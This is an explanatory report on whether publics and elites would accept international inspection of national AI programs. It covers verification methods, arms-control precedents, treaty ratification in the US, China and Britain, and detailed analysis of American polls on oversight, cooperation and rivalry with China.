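# Public and elite opinion on international inspection of national AI programs

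## What would a country be accepting, and whose consent would it need?

In an international inspection of a national AI program, people who answer to another state or to an international body examine a country's AI facilities, equipment or records. Researchers have proposed such inspections as a way to enforce agreements that would limit or oversee the most advanced AI systems. As of December 2026, no treaty sends foreign inspectors into AI data centers, so evidence on whether people would accept them has to come from polls on related questions, the stated positions of governments and political movements, and the history of arms control, in which rival states opened missile plants and chemical works to foreigners.

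Inspection is one part of verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Much verification happens from a distance, through satellites, intercepted communications or trade records, but these methods soon reach their limits with AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the threshold for reliable satellite detection at data centers drawing about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 high-end AI chips; smaller sites may escape notice. Photographs also do not show what the machines inside a data center of any size are computing. These limits explain the appeal of on-site inspection, in which inspectors visit the facility itself.

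Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven include on-site inspectors. Six provide for challenge inspections, which take place at short notice when one party suspects a violation. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, not the sovereignty objection, which is the argument that foreign or international authority over a domestic matter is illegitimate or dangerous in itself.

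### What inspectors would see

Developers make large AI models by running training programs on thousands of specialized chips, often for months. Much of an inspectorate's work would be counting those chips against a declared inventory, then checking that the work they did matches the owner's account. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to check that account. Sensors could record a data center's power use, and devices on the network could copy the traffic between chips. A secure computer could repeat portions of a training run to see whether the declared program and data produce the declared model. Inspectors could also interview staff.

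A visit to a developer would have a different purpose from a visit to a data center. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors checking that a company runs only authorized code, tests its models properly, applies the safeguards it has promised and maintains a sound safety culture. Some inspection would require few visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors install their own cameras inside data centers to make sure nobody removes or alters the chips.

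One of the more demanding proposals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work toward AI smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university or mid-sized company could afford, so the agreement would affect many institutions besides the well-known AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues concede that verification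 could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Leaks are a worry partly because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in effect has the model itself, the product of an enormous investment. Training methods are also trade secrets, and data centers hold users' private data. Governments face what *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that proves compliance may also expose a state to attack. For example, a registry of chip locations helps a verifier, but an army that counts its chips as part of its military strength will not want a rival to have the list. Harack and colleagues cite Iraq under Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly out of fear that foreign powers would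 use what they learned about the regime's security apparatus.

The problem is most acute with human inspectors, because they remember what they see. They may also change employers, and the companies under inspection would be glad to hire the people inspecting their competitors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares the $80,000 to $130,000 a year that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn with the $500,000 to $3 million that a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may make.

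Arms control partly addresses this problem through managed access, rules that let the inspected side shield secrets unrelated to compliance. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, the host opened the front of a missile but laid a soft cover over the contents, so that inspectors could count the warheads without learning their design (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, 2023). For AI, Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, would go further and have software do much of the inspection. Both sides would examine a checking program line by line and then run it on the secret data, and the verifier would receive only the result. The UK AI Security Institute, the company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a version of this. But Harack doubts that today's commercial technology would withstand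 a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it.

This uncertainty affects what a poll about "inspectors" can measure. Baker and colleagues note that the methods requiring the fewest outsiders on site still need years of engineering, while interviews and whistleblower programs could start with little preparation. So an early agreement would probably rely more on people than a later one would. Uppsala University (2026) expects oversight of leading models to stay selective and less intrusive than the strictest arms control, because deep access to systems and training data is harder to carry out and justify, though a strong political push could change that.

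### Whose inspectors

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden maintains a database of arms control agreements. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used it to study 99 compliance mechanisms, each a separate provision for checking compliance, in 33 treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. They sorted the mechanisms by whom the inspectors work for.

Most commonly, the parties inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Other treaties create a new inspection body. The Chemical Weapons Convention set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which has about 100 inspectors. The parties can also use an existing organisation.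 The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which now carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

The number of parties to an agreement largely predicts who inspects. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues worked from the same 99 mechanisms, though they count 31 agreements where the other team counts 33. In two-party agreements, 58 of 61 mechanisms rely on the parties' own inspectors. In agreements with more members, 53 percent do, while 26 percent rely on a body the treaty creates and 21 percent on an outside body. These figures count written provisions, so a treaty with many provisions weighs heavily, and they do not show how often inspections took place. Still, precedent suggests that a deal between only the United States and China would put Chinese officials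 in American data centers and American officials in Chinese ones. A poll about a neutral world agency would be weak evidence of how voters would react to that arrangement.

Institutional bodies, whether new or borrowed, conduct 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, although they account for only 21 percent of all mechanisms. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari add that states tend not to request a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspected state. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. That would solve this political problem but might well create another, because a government would be agreeing in advance to inspections that no other government had to take responsibility for requesting.

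Most of these precedents are old. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Few voters or legislators under fifty have followed a debate about admitting foreign inspectors to their own country.

### Four attitudes that polls can run together

Moving from general concern about AI to consent to an inspection takes several separate judgments. The questions in the table are illustrative and do not come from actual surveys.

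| Attitude | A question that would measure it | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting AI regulated | Should the government set safety rules for AI companies? | Whether any other country has a part in it |
| Wanting countries to cooperate | Should our country work with others on AI safety? | Whether cooperation includes binding rules or any checks |
| Trusting an international body | Would you trust an international agency to oversee AI? | Whether the agency could enter sites in the respondent's own country |
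| Admitting inspectors at home | Should our government let foreign inspectors examine AI data centers here? | Whom the inspectors answer to, what they may see, and whether rivals admit them too |

A person can hold any one of these views without holding those above or below it. Someone may favour strict national rules because they distrust foreign ones, or want an agency to inspect China without considering that it would also inspect sites in Virginia. A voter with no faith in the United Nations might still accept Chinese inspectors in exchange for American ones in China, on the model of Votkinsk and Utah. Survey results on regulation or cooperation are therefore weak evidence about attitudes to inspection, and trust in an international AI oversight body (an organisation of several states that would set, monitor or enforce rules) matters mainly for designs that use one.

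### Who must consent

A government can usually sign a treaty on its own authority. Ratification, the act that binds the country, often needs someone else's approval.

In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only with the advice and consent of the Senate, which takes two-thirds of the senators present. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, call this requirement the highest bar among democracies. If all 100 senators are present, 34 can block a treaty that a majority of the Senate and the public support.

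Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on treaties and important agreements. The committee has roughly 170 members and sits between the full legislature's yearly sessions. The State Council, China's cabinet, submits treaties to it. Since the Communist Party leadership controls this process, the committee is unlikely to reject a treaty. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues place the obstacles earlier, in strategic calculation and in bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. At that stage, the opinions of elites matter most. Elites are people with unusual influence on policy, such as officials, experts and company leaders.

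The British government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, ministers have to explain why they want to proceed, and a new period of 21 sitting days begins. In theory, the Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by repeating the vote. The House of Lords can force an explanation but cannot block the treaty. Parliament has more leverage when a treaty requires a change in domestic law, because it can refuse to pass the bill.

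Inspection often requires a change in domestic law, since foreign officials have no automatic right to enter private property, and private companies own most of the data centers in question. In making that change, a legislature can substantially restrict the access a treaty grants. The 1998 American law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect requires a warrant when a site's owner refuses entry, and it lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

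Several routes avoid the two-thirds vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) records informal arrangements as well as formal treaties in American practice. Congress can approve an agreement by ordinary legislation in both chambers, as it did in 1972 with the interim accord on Soviet and American missiles, which relied on satellites and other remote means rather than on-site inspection. Presidents also conclude some agreements on their own authority, but a federal statute requires a treaty or legislation for militarily significant limits on American armaments. It is unclear whether that statute would cover limits on AI. Governments can also make a political commitment that is not legally binding. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took that form, and Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues say its negotiators chose it to avoid the Senate.

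The Iran deal is a poor guide to how a country would admit inspectors to its own sites. It sent IAEA inspectors to Iranian sites but none to American ones, and the next US president abandoned it three years later. Other governments can also make some agreements without a legislative vote. China's State Council can approve lesser agreements without the Standing Committee, and British ministers need not lay a non-binding memorandum before Parliament. But an agreement made this way does not by itself give an inspector the right to enter a company's building.

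Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues studied 128 agreements, using the number of verification mechanisms to measure intrusiveness. They found no statistically significant link between intrusiveness and the share of signatories that fail to ratify. If anything, the share was slightly smaller where verification was more demanding. This is encouraging but limited evidence that tougher inspection does not deter ratification. Governments that could never accept inspectors may decline to sign, or may bargain the inspections away beforehand, and neither case would appear as a failure to ratify.

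### The position in December 2026

Governments are discussing common AI rules while older inspection arrangements are shrinking. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor. The United States has rejected centralised international control of AI, as Deccan Herald reported, and TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* describes ministers of the G20 group of large economies siding with its approach. Britain is trying a softer approach, and on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) lists the compact's four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks; and AI serves the public good and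 stays out of the hands of bad actors. The guardrail on independent experts comes closest to inspection, but it does not mention foreign inspectors or say whom the experts would answer to. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated British AI law. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the effort needs the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations and very tight deadlines. The UK AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

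## What do Americans say about international oversight of AI?

Most Americans favor some form of international oversight of AI when a pollster describes it to them, but few pollsters have mentioned inspectors. Researchers are known to have asked Americans directly about international inspection of large AI projects in only one survey, in which 77 percent of registered voters supported it. No known poll, including those from advocacy groups, describes foreign inspectors entering an American data center. The rest of the evidence concerns AI weapons, trust in various institutions, or cooperation with other countries.

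### The one direct question

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland ran that survey online from 16 to 23 February 2024, with 3,610 registered voters. It was a public consultation survey, in which respondents read a briefing and arguments on both sides before deciding. *Artificial Intelligence* (Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus, 2024) reports that experts from each side of the debate reviewed the text for accuracy and balance.

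The briefing described the fear that highly autonomous AI programs could escape human control and cause massive harm, and other experts' reply that no evidence supports it. Respondents also learned that more than half of the AI experts in a recent survey saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction.

Respondents then read about a proposed treaty under which member nations would agree on rules for large-scale AI programs, such as a requirement that human operators can always shut them down. A new international agency would "monitor and inspect" whether nations' projects follow those rules and help fix any problems. Members would have to disclose information about their programs "and agree to inspections", and non-members would be pressured to do the same. The text compared the plan to existing treaties on nuclear and biochemical weapons. Finally, respondents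 were asked whether the United States should actively work with other nations to create such a treaty.

Support for the treaty was 77 percent overall, with 84 percent of Democrats and 71 percent of Republicans in favour. It was 70 percent in the most Republican congressional districts and 79 percent in the most Democratic ones. Majorities in both parties also found the argument against the treaty convincing, though far more respondents found the argument in favour convincing. In announcing the results, the Program for Public Consultation listed the risk that international agencies may abuse their power among the objections that majorities accepted. Many supporters had therefore probably read a version of the sovereignty objection and seen some merit in it.

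This comes close to measuring consent to inspectors at home, because a country that joined the treaty would have to admit them. Still, the wording made agreement easier than it might be in practice. It referred to "nations'" projects, which could suggest government programs more than the private companies that own most American data centers. It did not indicate the inspectors' nationality or what they would see, such as model weights, trade secrets and users' data. A voter can also want the government to work toward a treaty without being ready to accept whatever text the negotiators agree on.

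Results for other proposals in the same survey, which Kull and colleagues also report, give another reason for caution.

| Proposal (February 2024) | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release for AI that makes important decisions about people | 81% | 76% | 88% |
| Treaty banning autonomous weapons, with UN inspection | 81% | 77% | 85% |
| Government audits of decision-making AI already in use | 77% | 74% | 82% |
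| **Treaty with an international agency to inspect large-scale AI projects** | **77%** | **71%** | **84%** |
| New federal agency for AI | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Disclosure to the government of how companies trained decision-making AI | 72% | 67% | 81% |

Three proposals on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, won between 83 and 86 percent support. All nine proposals in the survey won at least 72 percent, and the international agency did slightly better than the federal one. This may mean that voters are just as willing to give authority over AI to an international body, or that people who had just read a good deal about the dangers of AI were approving of regulation in general. The survey asked about the international proposals last, after the domestic ones.

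The sample is also limited because respondents belonged to opt-in panels. People who volunteer to take surveys can differ from other voters in ways that weighting does not correct. The survey is also nearly three years old, and its briefing described ChatGPT as a new program. When the Maryland researchers asked about AI again in 2025, they did not repeat the question.

### A weapons treaty with UN inspectors

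The researchers did repeat the question about lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on a target without a human decision. Under the proposed treaty, a United Nations agency would enforce a ban on such weapons. Member nations would have to disclose how their weapons use AI and "allow the UN agency to inspect their weapons systems".

Support for American work toward this weapons treaty was 81 percent in February 2024. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports 74 percent among 1,202 adults surveyed online between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The two samples are not quite comparable, since the first covered registered voters and the second all adults, and they came from different panels. The change of sample probably does not explain the whole fall, because support for testing AI programs before release barely moved, from 81 to 79 percent. Support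 for the treaty fell from 85 to 77 percent among Democrats, but only from 77 to 75 percent among Republicans.

Even after the fall in support, about three-quarters of respondents backed the treaty, having seen arguments on both sides. Sixty percent found it convincing that AI weapons would be more accurate than soldiers and that countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage. Sixty-four percent were convinced by the other opposing argument, that existing law already prohibits weapons that kill civilians indiscriminately. The two supporting arguments convinced 81 and 74 percent. This support should be more stable than answers to a quick yes-or-no question, because people who have already considered opposing arguments are less likely to change their minds when they first hear an opponent.

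The survey is also unusually good evidence on enforcement. Respondents read about UN inspection twice, the second time just before they decided, whereas a poll about banning a weapon can easily leave out how compliance would be checked. The inspection also applied to military equipment, which countries normally guard more closely than almost anything else. Inspection evidently does not stop most Americans from supporting a treaty they otherwise like.

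It is less clear how much respondents liked the inspection itself, because they were judging it together with the ban. Neither opposing argument mentioned the inspectors or the secrets they might learn, and the final question named only the ban. Someone strongly opposed to autonomous weapons could have voted in favour without giving the inspection clause much thought. Some of the support was also lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10 where 5 meant "just tolerable", 66 percent rated the proposal 6 or higher, so at least 8 of the 74 percentage points in favour came from people who considered it no better than tolerable.

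Popular support has not brought the United States closer to ratifying the treaty. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that more than a hundred countries supported a ban but that the United States and other major military powers did not.

The result also can't be assumed to apply to data centers. Autonomous weapons belong to armed forces, and respondents were deciding whether such weapons should exist at all. An AI inspectorate would enter private companies and examine a technology in which most Americans want their country to lead. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of adults rated the importance of American world leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10.

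### Who should run AI, and who should check it?

RAND, an American research institute, drew that figure from a survey of 2,000 adults on its American Life Panel in March and April 2025, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) uses the survey's two questions about oversight to argue that Americans are open to international governance of AI.

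In one question, respondents rated out of 10 how important it is that the most capable AI systems, those that match or surpass people, be "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". Seventy-eight percent answered 6 or higher, and 48 percent gave the top score. The question gave the US government and a non-profit organisation as examples of an overseer. Respondents could have had either an American regulator or a world agency in mind, so the result shows strong support for oversight but not who they thought should provide it.

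The other question was "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents picked one answer from a list:

- a foreign government
- a multinational partnership
- a public-private partnership
- private firms
- the US government
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most popular single answer. More than half of the people who gave a substantive answer chose one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues conclude that many Americans trust multiparty and international bodies to oversee AI effectively.

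The question does not support that conclusion very well because it is about who should manage and operate AI systems, and those are the organisations an inspector would examine. Trust in operators can differ from trust in inspectors. A voter might accept a private firm as operator only because somebody else checks its work, or trust a multinational laboratory to build AI while objecting to foreign inspectors in American companies.

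Sargent and colleagues defend their wording by saying that people are more likely to have views about who runs AI than about abstract governance. They also point to proposals to control AI by limiting who may operate the most powerful models. Their wording is reasonable for studying governance in general, but it doesn't separate inspecting AI from running it. They say a multinational arrangement could be an agency like the IAEA, with on-site inspections, or a shared research centre that runs advanced systems itself. Respondents chose among short labels, and some may have taken "a multinational partnership" to mean a group of global companies. The other popular choice, a public-private partnership, could be entirely American.

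Sargent and colleagues treat the popular answer "none of the above" as having no opinion, and for many respondents it probably meant that. But people would also naturally choose it if they distrusted every candidate on the list or did not want anybody to operate such systems.

In a more indirect test, Sargent and colleagues used a regression to estimate how a person's rating of the importance of monitoring relates to the operator they would trust, controlling for age, income, sex and views on American and Chinese leadership in AI. The model compares each answer with "none of the above". The coefficient for a multinational partnership is 0.208 per point on the monitoring scale.

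The coefficient of 0.208 is a change in the logarithm of the odds, so with each additional point in the monitoring rating, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" are multiplied by e^0.208, or about 1.23. If 50 people in one group choose a partnership for every 100 who choose "none of the above", the model predicts about 62 for every 100 in an otherwise identical group that rates monitoring one point higher. The odds at a rating of 10 are about 2.8 times the odds at a rating of 5.

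This association is real, but it is weaker evidence of internationalism than it may seem, because people who care about monitoring also lean toward the US government. The coefficient for the US government is 0.111, and the coefficient for a multinational partnership is 0.097 higher. Each extra point therefore raises the odds of choosing the partnership over the US government by only about 10 percent.

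Americans who want AI monitored more closely are also less likely to choose a foreign government. Each additional point on the monitoring scale is associated with about 31 percent lower odds of doing so (coefficient −0.369). This matters for a two-party agreement with China, in which Chinese officials would probably do the inspecting. The question concerned operators, not inspectors, but it gives no reason to think that these Americans would welcome another government as inspector. People who worry more about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to trust the US government or private firms, but this worry had no statistically significant link to choosing a multinational partnership.

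Americans gave a much less international answer when asked about regulating technology, which is closer to inspection than operating it is. *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*, by Smeltz and El Baz, reports a poll of 1,022 adults conducted from 27 to 29 June 2025 by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the polling company Ipsos. Only 5 percent said international organisations should be most responsible for regulating advanced technology. The most common choice was a consortium of specialist researchers and academics, with 26 percent, while 21 percent chose the federal government and 7 percent chose technology companies.

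Respondents were naming the body with the most responsibility, so the result does not mean that 95 percent would reject an international inspectorate. Someone who wants Washington in charge could still accept international inspectors in a supporting role. The poll also covered quantum computing, which few respondents knew much about. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that international bodies are Americans' first choice. RAND's list had no option for independent experts, which may have led more respondents to choose partnerships.

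Respondents to a Gallup survey also favored experts. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, found that 72 percent of adults wanted independent experts to test and evaluate AI systems for safety before release, while 48 percent wanted the government to do so and 37 percent the companies themselves. An inspectorate might therefore gain support by presenting its staff as technical specialists. Neither poll shows whether people would still favor experts after learning that some of them were foreign.

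### Working with other countries

In its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American nonprofit that studies technology and national security, Gallup also asked whether the United States should develop AI with other countries or alone. Forty-two percent preferred to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14 percent alone. The remaining quarter chose none of the three. Fifty-eight percent of Democrats favoured the broad coalition, compared with 30 percent of Republicans, but only 19 percent of Republicans wanted the country to work alone.

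These answers concern partners in building AI. Countries that develop a technology together may share research and costs without giving anyone the right to inspect their facilities, and close allies often have the least reason to inspect each other. The options also left out rivals, though an agreement to limit advanced AI would need China most of all. A preference for working with friendly countries is little evidence of how Americans would view an agreement with China.

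Americans divide more evenly on questions about regulation than on questions about partners. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports a poll, conducted from 15 to 18 May 2026, of 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. Fifty-one percent wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and 49 percent preferred it to act alone. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone, and independents split evenly. Age made less difference than party. Voters aged 65 and over favoured coordination by 54 to 45 percent, and those under 30 were almost evenly divided.

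The striking contrast with Gallup's results for Republicans may come partly from Gallup's question mentioning allies, since "other countries" could include any country. Regulation also implies limits on what Americans may do at home, which a development partnership need not.

A few weeks later, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about a proposal for shared safety standards in an online survey on 10 and 11 June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Respondents read that the United States might work with other countries on standards for the most advanced AI, similar to agreements on nuclear technology or aviation safety. In the question, supporters say the risks cross borders and that coordination with allies would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. Opponents say such agreements could constrain American AI, "give foreign governments influence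 over U.S. companies" and slow the country down while China continues without restrictions.

Fifty-five percent supported the proposal for shared standards, 26 percent opposed it and 19 percent were unsure. The question included a warning about foreign influence, so it tests the sovereignty objection better than a simple question about cooperation would. Even with that warning, neither party had a majority against shared standards. But governments can agree to shared standards while leaving each country to check its own companies, so this result does not measure support for international inspection.

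In AIPI's poll, 65 percent of the same respondents supported a formal federal safety review for advanced models, again after reading arguments on both sides. Republicans and Democrats were almost identical, at 66 and 64 percent. Support for shared international standards was 17 points lower among Republicans, at 49 percent, 9 points lower among Democrats, at 55 percent, and 5 points lower among independents, at 60 percent. The two proposals also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure only unease about foreign authority. Still, these results suggest that the party divide over AI oversight widens when other countries are involved. In the Maryland survey of 2024, by contrast, the divide was 13 points for both the federal and the international agency.

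The most awkward result for inspection may be one about cybersecurity. Seventy percent of AIPI's respondents supported requiring AI companies to protect their systems well enough to keep foreign governments from obtaining proprietary technology, and 14 percent were opposed. Republicans supported the requirement by 71 to 12 percent and Democrats by 65 to 19. These voters might well accept inspectors whose access was narrow and closely supervised, an arrangement known as managed access. But opponents could present any foreign inspector as a way for another government to get American technology, and supporters of inspection would need to explain managed access to voters who have probably never heard of it.

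## Does support survive rivalry with China and a change of wording?

In most polls, half or more of Americans still favor caution on AI after hearing that China might pull ahead. But the margin often shrinks, and a change of wording can move the result by 20 points or more. The questions are about what American companies and the American government should do on their own, and none mentions foreign inspectors. They are still indirectly relevant to inspection, because few voters would accept inspectors enforcing limits they did not want.

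### Two September polls, 22 points apart

In September 2026, CBS News found that 55 percent of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, while Quinnipiac University found 77 percent. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives the wording of both polls.

CBS and the polling company YouGov asked what American AI companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development". Quinnipiac asked respondents which of four statements came closest to their thinking. The two cautious statements were that companies should stop developing powerful AI systems and that they should slow down, in both cases "until their safety can be evaluated".

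| | CBS News/YouGov | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 16–18 September | 24–27 September |
| Sample | 2,051 adults | 1,202 adults |
| Subject | AI research and development | Powerful AI systems |
| Stop | 12% | 30%, until evaluation is possible |
| Slow down | 43% | 47%, until evaluation is possible |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% |
| Go faster | 7% | 5% |

The answer "stop" accounts for 18 of the gap's 22 points. The condition probably explains much of this, since it makes the halt temporary. Someone who would never give up on AI can still want companies to wait for a safety check. The condition also implies that nobody can yet vouch for these systems, which makes continuing sound reckless.

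The subject of the question may matter too. "Powerful AI systems" sounds more dangerous than "research", which can bring medicine to mind, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes Americans as optimistic about scientific advances from AI. The polling methods also differ: YouGov uses an online panel, and Quinnipiac normally telephones people. Sampling error is far too small to explain the 22-point gap, but nobody randomly assigned the two wordings to similar groups, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

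An agreement with inspections would resemble Quinnipiac's version more than CBS's, because it would tie limits to some kind of check. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent of respondents would also require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Respondents were not told in either question who would do the evaluating, and most probably imagined Americans.

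The polls' sponsors, CBS and Quinnipiac, both gain attention from a striking result, but neither campaigns for a particular AI policy. CBS is a broadcaster, and Quinnipiac ran its poll with its own schools of computing and business.

In the CBS poll, 68 percent of Democrats, 58 percent of independents and 41 percent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. Quinnipiac published no party figures for its question. Republicans seem readier to say that AI is moving too fast than to ask companies to slow down. Hendrix lists two other polls from the following weeks in which many Republicans called the pace too fast, 54 percent in AP-NORC's and 59 percent in one by The Economist and YouGov. CBS interviewed people just after President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", which may have discouraged some Republicans from supporting a slowdown.

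### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey offers a cleaner test of wording, because it set the same proposal against different alternatives. One proposal was a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research shows they would be safe. Another was a ban on new data centers in the respondent's community.

| Proposal and alternative | All | Republicans | Democrats |
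|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, against no regulation | 63% | 56% | 73% |
| The same ban, against mandatory safety measures | 21% | 18% | 26% |
| Ban on local data centers, against data centers with no AI rules | 57% | 49% | 63% |
| The same local ban, against data centers with AI safeguards | 38% | 29% | 44% |

Support for the ban on more powerful AI fell by 42 points once respondents had a moderate option. Many of them evidently wanted some control over AI and chose whichever option offered it. An international treaty with inspectors could look moderate next to a ban and drastic next to voluntary standards, so pollsters could create either impression without saying anything false.

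The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) draws a more confident conclusion from different questions. It finds support ranging from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions of a question about federal oversight. Support was highest when respondents chose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, which only 8 percent preferred. It was lowest for a proposal to have government experts test models for national security risks, which respondents read together with the criticism that it might give the government too much influence over private companies.

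These results are good evidence that a majority wants domestic oversight, even though the eight versions of the question describe somewhat different policies. But the institute's proposal for shared international standards got 55 percent support, less than any of the eight. The question about that proposal named China, which none of the federal oversight questions did.

The closest the eight came to rivalry was a question about whether government should focus on AI opportunity or on safety review. Its introduction mentioned leaders who wanted American companies to "stay ahead of foreign competitors". Sixty-nine percent still preferred safety review (74 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans). However, neither option mentioned foreign competitors, and the question did not suggest that a review would make the United States lose its lead.

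The AI Policy Institute, which wrote the survey questions, aims to influence policymakers. It calls partisan differences negligible. That is fair for a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, which 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans support, but less so for the choice between a ban and no regulation, where the gap is 17 points. The off-switch question included no opposing argument, but most of the questions about the institute's policy proposals did, which makes the survey more balanced than many by advocacy groups.

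### What Americans would give up

Support for caution depends heavily on the trade-off presented in the question. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, 8 in 10 registered voters favored careful development to manage risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities across groups favored caution, with Democrats among the most supportive (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). The choice was easy because a country can develop AI carefully and still expect to stay ahead.

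In April 2026, Change Research, a polling company that sells access to its data, stated the cost more explicitly, asking 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority did. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats and independents, though more of them favored regulation than opposed it. In 2025, when the company described the cost as American firms becoming less competitive globally, a majority in every party wanted stricter rules. Most voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

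Politico published a less favorable result in September 2026. Sixty-three percent of its respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters in particular considered it important to stay ahead of other countries.

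Voters can fear extinction and oppose slowing down without contradiction if they expect Chinese companies to build the dangerous system anyway once American ones stop. For these voters, an agreement that also binds China removes the main reason for racing. Opposition to a unilateral slowdown is therefore weak evidence of opposition to a joint one, especially if inspectors could confirm that China had slowed down too. The Politico result does show that an American government would struggle to justify restraint while China's compliance was in doubt.

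An older poll measured how much a reminder about China changed the same people's answers. McLaughlin & Associates surveyed 2,000 registered voters online from 11 to 14 May 2024 for America's New Majority Project, in partnership with Gingrich360, the company of former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich. Respondents first chose between policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible and policies that limit its development. They then read that slowing down could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in AI. Asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43 percent chose Chinese leadership in AI and 36 percent chose rapid development at home. The pollsters then repeated the original question.

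*Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (America's New Majority Project, 2024) reports that support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent, while support for developing as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent. The fall was similar in both parties, from 66 to 50 percent among Republicans and from 64 to 50 percent among Democrats. CBS, by contrast, found a 27-point gap between the parties in 2026. The questions differ, but the comparison suggests that slowing AI has become a more partisan issue since 2024.

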